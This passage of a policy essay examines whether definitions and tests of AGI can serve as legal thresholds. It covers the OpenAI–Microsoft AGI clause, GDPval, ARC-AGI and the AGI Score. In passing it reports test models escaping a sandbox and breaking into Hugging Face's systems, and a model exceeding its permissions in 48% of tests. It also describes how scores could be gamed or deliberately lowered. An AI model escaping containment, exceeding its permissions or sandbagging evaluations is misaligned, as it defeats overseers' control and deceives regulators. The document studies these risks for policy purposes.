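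CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* reported, from OpenAI's description of its own structure, that OpenAI's nonprofit board had the final say on when the company had reached AGI, and that AGI was excluded from OpenAI's licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft. Under those terms, Microsoft would have kept the older models but received no rights to the new one. Willison describes a harsher clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Under either version, Microsoft stood to lose a great deal from a decision made by OpenAI's board.

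In 2023 the companies reportedly added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI. Neither company has published that agreement, so this account relies on press reports. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

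The $100 billion trigger makes sense as a term between investors. OpenAI had capped what its early backers could earn, and the trigger meant that Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay those backers in full. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, disclosed at the Musk trial, in which Microsoft aimed for a return of similar size, $92 billion on about $13 billion.

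The clause still gave OpenAI leverage. By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft withheld approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed, according to another report by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

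### The expert panel

The companies settled the dispute on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel verified it, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology and to sell access to its models through the Azure cloud service would also last only until AGI. But a declaration would now affect less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel found, including models built after AGI.

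The panel settled who decides whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. OpenAI could no longer release itself from its obligations by announcing that it had succeeded, so Microsoft could no longer complain that its partner was judging its own case. In the audit of power, Aguilera Briones asks who certifies that a system meets a definition. For the first time, it was someone other than the company that would gain.

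The companies did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them, or publish the definition they would apply. If the charter's wording governed, the experts would first have to agree on what counts as "most" work. The profit test, if it still applied, would have required skill in forecasting a company's earnings more than an understanding of AI.

The panel could also review only a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make. That suited the contract, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI and Microsoft needed protection from a false claim. But if a safety law required developers to test a model or delay its release once it reached AGI, they would have a reason never to declare it, and a panel that had to wait for a declaration might never meet. A regulator who adopted such a panel would have to let it open cases itself.

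The October terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models had to stay within numerical limits on compute. OpenAI said only that these limits were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. Microsoft could have checked such a limit while planning a training run, without asking experts whether the result would be AGI.

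### The end of the clause

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which raised the question of what rights Microsoft still had. In the *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed, but they did not give the definition.

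Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) said on April 27, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, that it would keep sharing the same percentage of revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

The announcement does not mention AGI, so observers had to infer that the clause was gone. Willison did so the same day, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, written for a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. The press report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause and gave the revenue share as 20%.

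With billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft had therefore replaced AGI with two dates and a cap. They said the new terms gave them "greater predictability". A safety regulator can't simply copy this solution, because a date doesn't measure what a model can do. But the regulator should notice that even a definition written for just two parties, who had excellent lawyers and could renegotiate it whenever they liked, proved too uncertain to keep.

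OpenAI also began to put less weight on the term elsewhere. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new company principles in April. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focus less on a future AGI than the charter did. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also commits to updating its positions as it learns more. That is reasonable for a company, but a law that relied on OpenAI's own definition would change whenever OpenAI revised it.

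OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). His answer supports the common reading of the April terms. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel.

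Altman had been less enthusiastic, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in a recent podcast interview, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Siegler thought Brockman was now using the word largely as a marketing term too, since calling a product AGI no longer had any downside for the company.

### Which work, and which humans

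Reporters at the Astra launch applied different definitions of AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the model with the charter's definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, used another of OpenAI's definitions, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this definition doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, or at what. The charter's definition at least specifies which area of performance to assess, but most of its words can also be interpreted in more than one way.

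"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or pay. Suppose an economy has 60 care workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 programmers who earn $100,000 each, and an AI system outperforms all the programmers but none of the care workers. The programmers hold 40% of the jobs but earn 69% of the pay, so the system is AGI if "most" refers to pay but not if it refers to jobs.

"Economically valuable" makes the result depend on prices, and AI changes prices. Suppose the same system becomes so cheap that programmers' pay falls to $20,000. Programming then accounts for only 31% of total pay, so the system is no longer AGI by either count, although its abilities have not changed. Johnson adds that wages, regulation and institutions all affect what counts as valuable, and that the definition ranks economic output above values such as care and ethical judgement. This measure includes a nanny's paid childcare but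 not the same work done by a parent at home.

A drafter could avoid the problem of changing prices by fixing a list of work in advance, but the list would become outdated. A list written in the United States in 1800 would have consisted mostly of farm work.

The charter also doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. An average bookkeeper, an expert bookkeeper and a randomly chosen person would set very different standards. Small changes in wording can also change the standard. Fortune's paraphrase of OpenAI's definition refers to performing most valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better, which excludes physical work and lets a system qualify by matching humans, whereas the charter requires it to outperform them.

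The charter also doesn't mention cost or reliability. A system that writes better contracts than a lawyer might cost more to run than the lawyer's salary. Another might write better contracts on average but, in one of every hundred, leave out the clause that protects the client. An employer would care about both. "Highly autonomous" is a matter of degree. At the Astra briefing, the OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese said that the company expected people to delegate more complex work, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". The panel would also have had to decide whether a system that still takes direction is highly autonomous.

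### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI has tried to turn part of the definition into a test. In September 2025 it released GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, including social workers, film editors and real estate agents. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that people with an average of 14 years in their fields wrote the tasks, such as making spreadsheets and slide decks from reference files. Graders then compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Tejal Patwardhan, an OpenAI researcher, called the test "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI" in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

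GDPval therefore specifies some of what the charter leaves open. The work is a fixed list of office tasks, the humans used for comparison are experienced professionals, and graders judge quality. In the first results, on 220 tasks, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. In a later update, the top model reached roughly 74%.

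Even if "most" means more than half, a score of 74% does not show that a model meets the charter's definition, because the score includes ties and the charter requires a system to outperform people. The tasks also come with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. Transformer notes that 44 occupations are far from representative of the whole workforce.

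The independent testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, which gives models chess-style Elo ratings based on how often one model's work beats another's. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A nine-point lead means the top model would win only about 51% of comparisons with the second. These ratings are useful for choosing between models, but a lead over another model does not show that either outperforms a person.

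OpenAI's president announced the AGI era when the company launched Astra, but the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test derived from OpenAI's own measure of economically valuable tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on an earlier version of the test, which means Sol's work would win about 56% of the time. One likely reason is that Astra took fewer steps per task, 24 against Sol's 45. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also pointed out that OpenAI had left one of its own economic-work benchmarks out of the launch. Astra was much stronger in other areas, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in software engineering, science and computer use.

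The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, is a harder test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Half of the projects had taken a person more than about eleven hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index came out, the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

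Within about a month, one test of economically valuable work showed the best AI nearly level with professionals, and another showed it failing 39 out of 40 projects. AI has advanced a great deal since, and neither figure describes today's systems. The results differed because of how the tests were designed. GDPval uses short tasks that suit a text-based model, while the index uses whole projects, many of them visual, in which one corrupted file or missing scene can make the result useless to a client. A regulator's choice of which test to write into law would therefore have decided whether AI appeared close to matching professionals.

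### Profit, jobs and danger

A trigger based on profits already earned seems to avoid these problems, and it would pass the repeatability test better than any other economic definition. Accountants have agreed rules for measuring profit, outside auditors check their work, and companies that lie about it face legal penalties. But the reported clause referred to the ability to generate profits, which nobody can audit. OpenAI could have forecast $100 billion and Microsoft a lower figure, both in good faith.

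Even audited profit is a poor measure of danger. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as evidence of AGI. A model that its developer gave away could help someone build a weapon and earn nothing. Profit also depends on competition, since two equally capable systems competing on price would each earn less than either would alone. And a company that wanted to stay below a profit threshold could cut its prices or spend the money on data centres.

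A model's economic value is a poor measure of whether it will stay within its permissions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, though a customer might pay much the same for spreadsheets from either model.

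The case for economic definitions is stronger when the feared harm is economic. If a legislature wants to pay to retrain workers displaced by AI, the number of jobs lost to AI is close to what it cares about, and it can wait for the data before acting. A system able to do most paid work could plausibly also do most of the work of a criminal gang or an army, but a system could have the skills for that long before it could do most people's jobs.

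Labour substitution fails the timing test because employers have to buy the system, reorganise around it and stop hiring before any effect appears in employment statistics. Economists may then argue for years about the cause. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during testing, when they had replaced no workers. Benchmarks such as GDPval can pass the timing test because evaluators can run them before release, but they measure performance on a sample of tasks, not the effect on the economy. Developers can also game them by training models on similar tasks.

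In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise would therefore apply before AGI existed, when it would be useful to stop racing. But this condition also makes the definition harder to apply, because people would have to agree on how likely AGI is when they can't agree on how to recognise it.

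As a legal trigger, the charter's definition fails on repeatability and risk relevance. It passes on timing only if someone first turns it into a capability test, and whoever chooses the tasks can bias the result. The panel created by the contract was a credible decision-maker for six months, but its authority came from an agreement between two companies and ended when that agreement did.

A much narrower threshold did affect Astra's release. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model could reach that level. According to Fried, the company also restricted the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

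## Scores for general intelligence: universal intelligence, ARC-AGI and the AGI Score

Regulators can identify the largest banks by their total assets. Several researchers have proposed a similar figure for general intelligence, one that measures mental ability itself instead of the paid work or profit it leads to. Their proposals range from an equation that nobody can solve to a set of puzzle games that the public can play in a web browser.

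### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested "artificial general intelligence" as a book title, also helped write what is probably the most exact definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' informal definitions and found that they shared a core idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined this ability mathematically.

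In Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An environment can be any game or task a computer could simulate. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. The best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time.

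The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and μ is one of them. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards in all the environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

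Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A basic program that only remembers which actions have worked before would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected result.

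Although every symbol has an exact meaning, nobody can calculate the score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can work out K in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove it. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but nobody can establish how close it is.

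Legg and Hutter accept this because they distinguish a definition from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes all of them. Legg and Hutter therefore want to define the ideal as well as possible, then look for better tests of it. This approach is reasonable for mathematicians, but a regulator needs a test, and the randomness example shows how a company could game one.

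A more serious problem than computation is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would take only a few bits to describe, and Deep Blue would score highly. Legg and Hutter knew that a different language could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and listed objectivity among the measure's virtues. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded instead that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that a bad choice of language can make even AIXI behave very badly. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring a natural programming language, for example one that a short program can translate into some standard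 language, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

Critics also object to giving simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects weighting them by Occam's razor. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. Describing a hospital's computer network takes far more than that, so two agents could have nearly equal universal intelligence even if only one of them could break into the network.

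Universal intelligence therefore fails the tests of timing and repeatability, because officials can't calculate a score and so can't apply the definition at any time. It also fails the test of risk relevance. No institution rules on it, and a company allowed to choose the reference machine could determine its own ranking.

### Learning new puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, a definition that led to tests people could run. By this definition, a program that needs millions of practice games to match the skill a person gains in an afternoon is less intelligent than that person. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet later set up with Mike Knoop, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

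Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 squares on a side. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An easy rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The puzzles require basic ideas about objects and shapes, but no language or schooling, and people take about 30 seconds over each.

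In 2020 the best of 913 competing teams solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Language models also did poorly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, scored much higher. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96.0% by early 2026.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format of the earlier test but required several steps of reasoning for each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported that pure language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits, though each puzzle had been solved by at least two people. About a year later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

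Some of that progress probably came from practice. ARC's files store colours as digits. The foundation's technical report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that Gemini 3's reasoning on one puzzle mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's code, although the testers had neither supplied the code nor named the test. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions. After so much practice, the model has little left to learn during the test, so its score is a poor measure of how efficiently it learns.

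The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, consists of short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has a few controls, but nobody explains the rules or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't affect it. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI.

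The foundation tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the players who completed it. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, so the human figure does not mean that a typical person solves every game. Unlike OpenAI's charter, ARC-AGI-3 specifies which humans a system has to outperform, but they are only the ones who completed the level.

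### The newest results and their cost

The gap closed in less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The harness is the software that connects the model to the game, and it accounts for most of the difference between the scores. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In one series of runs with that second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could win the games.

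The foundation published its latest results on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's preferred harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%.

Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for the whole set of games, and its 62.7% score cost about $26,000. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it, so $19,000 would have paid for more than a thousand completed games. The foundation also estimated that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Astra was therefore more efficient than people in moves but far less efficient in money. Chollet's definition requires efficiency, so anyone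 applying it has to decide which resource to count.

Costs are much lower on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public puzzles for $0.000035 per puzzle. This year's ARC-AGI-2 competition limits entrants to modest hardware, and its winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports that a compressed open model scored 87.22% in a twelve-hour run on four graphics processors.

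### A test that changes when AI solves it

Astra has passed human parity on ARC Prize's own measure of efficiency, but the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

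This fits the purpose of the series, which is to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. The technical report calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". A test that every model passes is useless to researchers and ought to be replaced, but replacing it causes trouble for a law that relies on it. Suppose a statute in early 2026 had required a safety review for any model that scored 85% on "ARC-AGI". Gemini 3 Deep Think would have needed a review under the first version, where it scored 96.0%, but not under the second, where it fell short by less than half a point. No model would have come close to 85% on the third.

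A drafter could avoid this by naming the version, as American regulations do when they adopt a particular year's edition of a private electrical or fire code. The law would also have to name the harness, since a threshold of 85% would have covered Astra under one harness but not the other. With both fixed, the test does fairly well on repeatability and passes on timing.

ARC-AGI scores can mislead regulators about risk. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. That is far above what the public reasoning systems of March 2025 achieved, though a model of that size is unlikely to be much use to a criminal. The opposite error, a low score for a risky model, is worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recounts that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 that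 the company was puzzled. The same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and it often exceeded its permissions when OpenAI tested it without safeguards. A rule that covered only models with high scores on these games would have missed it.

OpenAI tripled the score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. A company that wanted to stay under a legal threshold could leave both settings off during the test and turn them on for customers. The foundation keeps some games secret to stop developers from training on them, which helps prevent inflated scores but not deliberately low ones.

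Because the games are secret, outsiders also can't repeat an official test without the foundation, ARC Prize. It certifies results itself and has appointed an independent academic panel to audit the process, but it also announced that five leading AI companies were sponsoring the third version. Sponsorship doesn't show that anyone has altered a score, but a public authority would still want to pay for the testing itself before attaching a legal duty to the result.

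A regulator could make better use of ARC-AGI as a warning, without attaching duties to any particular score. When systems go from below 1% to nearly 100% on unfamiliar games in under six months, officials have good reason to ask for new tests of hacking and weapons skills before the next scheduled review. It would do little harm if the foundation replaced the test, because officials would only need the new version to detect that something had changed.

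### Ten parts of the mind

Aguilera Briones describes tests of efficient learning and tests of breadth of ability as measuring separate quantities, not as rival estimates of one. The best-known score for breadth is the AGI Score, from *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). It compares AI with an educated adult on a scale from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues based the AGI Score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests for people follow to some degree. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and using factor analysis to see which results rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts, which suggests that one broad ability lies behind both. The theory has more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and general intelligence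 at the top. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical and sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and drew ten domains for machines from the rest.

Each domain is worth ten points:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
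| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
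| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI, because a system that can't retain what it learns has to start again in every conversation. Developers work around the problem by letting models take in very long texts, so that a model can reread an entire project each time. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that people can mistake them for real breadth.

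Published scores lag behind current models. The website by Hendrycks and colleagues gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 figures. Today's models would certainly do better in several domains, but their memory scores are hard to predict. Frieder's game-playing agents write confirmed rules and discarded guesses into files, which they consult after their working context has run out. An agent that kept such a file could probably recall last weekend's film. One evaluator might award the points because the agent did the task, and another might withhold them because the file is a workaround.

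Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available. They acknowledge that different graders may reach different totals. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for companies to train a model on the exact test, but the variation between graders is a weakness in a legal threshold. If the threshold were 70%, a company that scored its model at 69% and a regulator that scored it at 71% would end up in court. Even the published total for GPT-5 has varied slightly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave it as 58%.

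### Two systems with the same score

An average can also hide the difference between a harmless system and a dangerous one. The numbers below are invented. System A is a voice companion for elderly people that speaks and listens perfectly and remembers the names of its users' grandchildren, but reasons badly. System B is a research agent that can't hear and forgets everything overnight, but reads, calculates and plans extremely well.

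| Domain (invented scores) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 6 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 7 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 2 | 10 |
| Working memory | 6 | 7 |
| Long-term memory storage | 9 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | 8 |
| Visual processing | 6 | 3 |
| Auditory processing | 10 | 0 |
| Speed | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **60** | **60** |

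Both systems score 60%, but only System B could plausibly find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it. If a law imposed safety duties at 70%, it would cover neither system. System B would reach the threshold if its developer gave it perfect hearing, though this would barely improve its ability to hack. A developer whose system had already reached the threshold could lower its score by ten points by leaving hearing out.

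Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that the total "could be misleading", because a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be badly impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total. That would help here, because anyone who saw the two columns would examine System B first.

The profile still doesn't measure danger. Suppose the developer of System B retrained it without any detailed material on viruses or hacking. It might keep every point, because the general knowledge questions cover what educated people commonly know, and few of them know how to make a virus more infectious. Two systems with identical profiles could therefore differ greatly in the harm they could do. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately, by the ability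 to create a pandemic pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

Other critics want a better formula for the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could make up for having almost no memory by earning nine points for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the plain average and proposes a measure that accounts for how coherent the abilities are. A simple alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so that a zero in any domain makes the total zero. System A would then score about 55% and System B would score zero. This is arguably a fairer measure of how general they are, but a regulator who relied on it would ignore System B, the more dangerous of the two.

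The AGI Score meets the timing criterion but is only partly repeatable. It does not meet the risk relevance criterion, and companies could game it by dropping an ability that customers hardly use. Nobody has the authority to certify a score.

### Who chooses the weights

The AGI Score gives one point for drawing circles with a mouse and one point for planning. Psychologists can't say whether the two deserve equal weight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many other weights would be reasonable, and say they weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor skill. A chatbot with perfect mental abilities and no body would therefore score 50% on that measure but could score 100% on the AGI Score.

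Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that choices like these are unavoidable because intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health or Gallie's contested concepts. Anyone who decides what belongs in an intelligence test also decides which abilities are worth having. Leaving out physical tasks, for instance, treats mental work as more important than manual work. Other definitions of AGI include physical tasks. The test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

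The paper appeared before the AGI Score, but it reviews long-standing objections to the human tests the score derives from. Critics have accused those tests of disadvantaging disabled people and racial minorities. Factor analysis can show that a single cause might explain why scores rise and fall together, but it can't rule out other explanations. Psychologists also check new intelligence tests against old ones, which is circular. The psychologist Edwin Boring made this point a century ago when he wrote that intelligence is "what the tests test".

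Legg and Hutter also wrote that the choice and weighting of problems in a standard test reflect its makers' culture and values. They hoped to avoid this by relying on the theory of computation, but their measure still depends on a human decision about which reference machine to use. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which rate performance and generality separately, were introduced as a neutral common vocabulary, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgements in them too.

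They consider value judgements legitimate if people make them openly, but object to presenting them as technical findings. They don't conclude that people should stop defining machine intelligence. They want more of the public to help decide what kinds are worth building, so that a few large companies don't decide alone.

Every threshold involves a value judgement, so that alone doesn't disqualify a public rule. Most American states set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08%, and Utah sets it at 0.05%. The states disagree about how much risk to accept, but their police measure the same substance, and everyone accepts that it makes driving more dangerous. With a score for general intelligence, the value judgement also determines what the evaluators measure. A legislature that adopted the AGI Score would accept thirty-three researchers' view of which abilities make up an educated mind,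 which has little to do with public safety.

If a legislature does want a composite score, it should at least set the weights itself, or tell a regulator to do so after public consultation, and give reasons based on harm. A country worried about attacks on its power grid could then give planning more weight than drawing circles with a mouse. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a government's capacity to contest, certify and revise a definition taken from elsewhere.

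## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for general intelligence in 2023 and revised it in 2025. It is similar to the 0-to-5 scale engineers use for self-driving cars, which lets a law treat a car that only keeps to its lane differently from one that needs no driver. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, rate how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. They don't add abilities up into a total, so they don't have to decide how many points planning is worth. They hoped that shared definitions would help regulators set clear criteria and help researchers compare models.

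### Six principles

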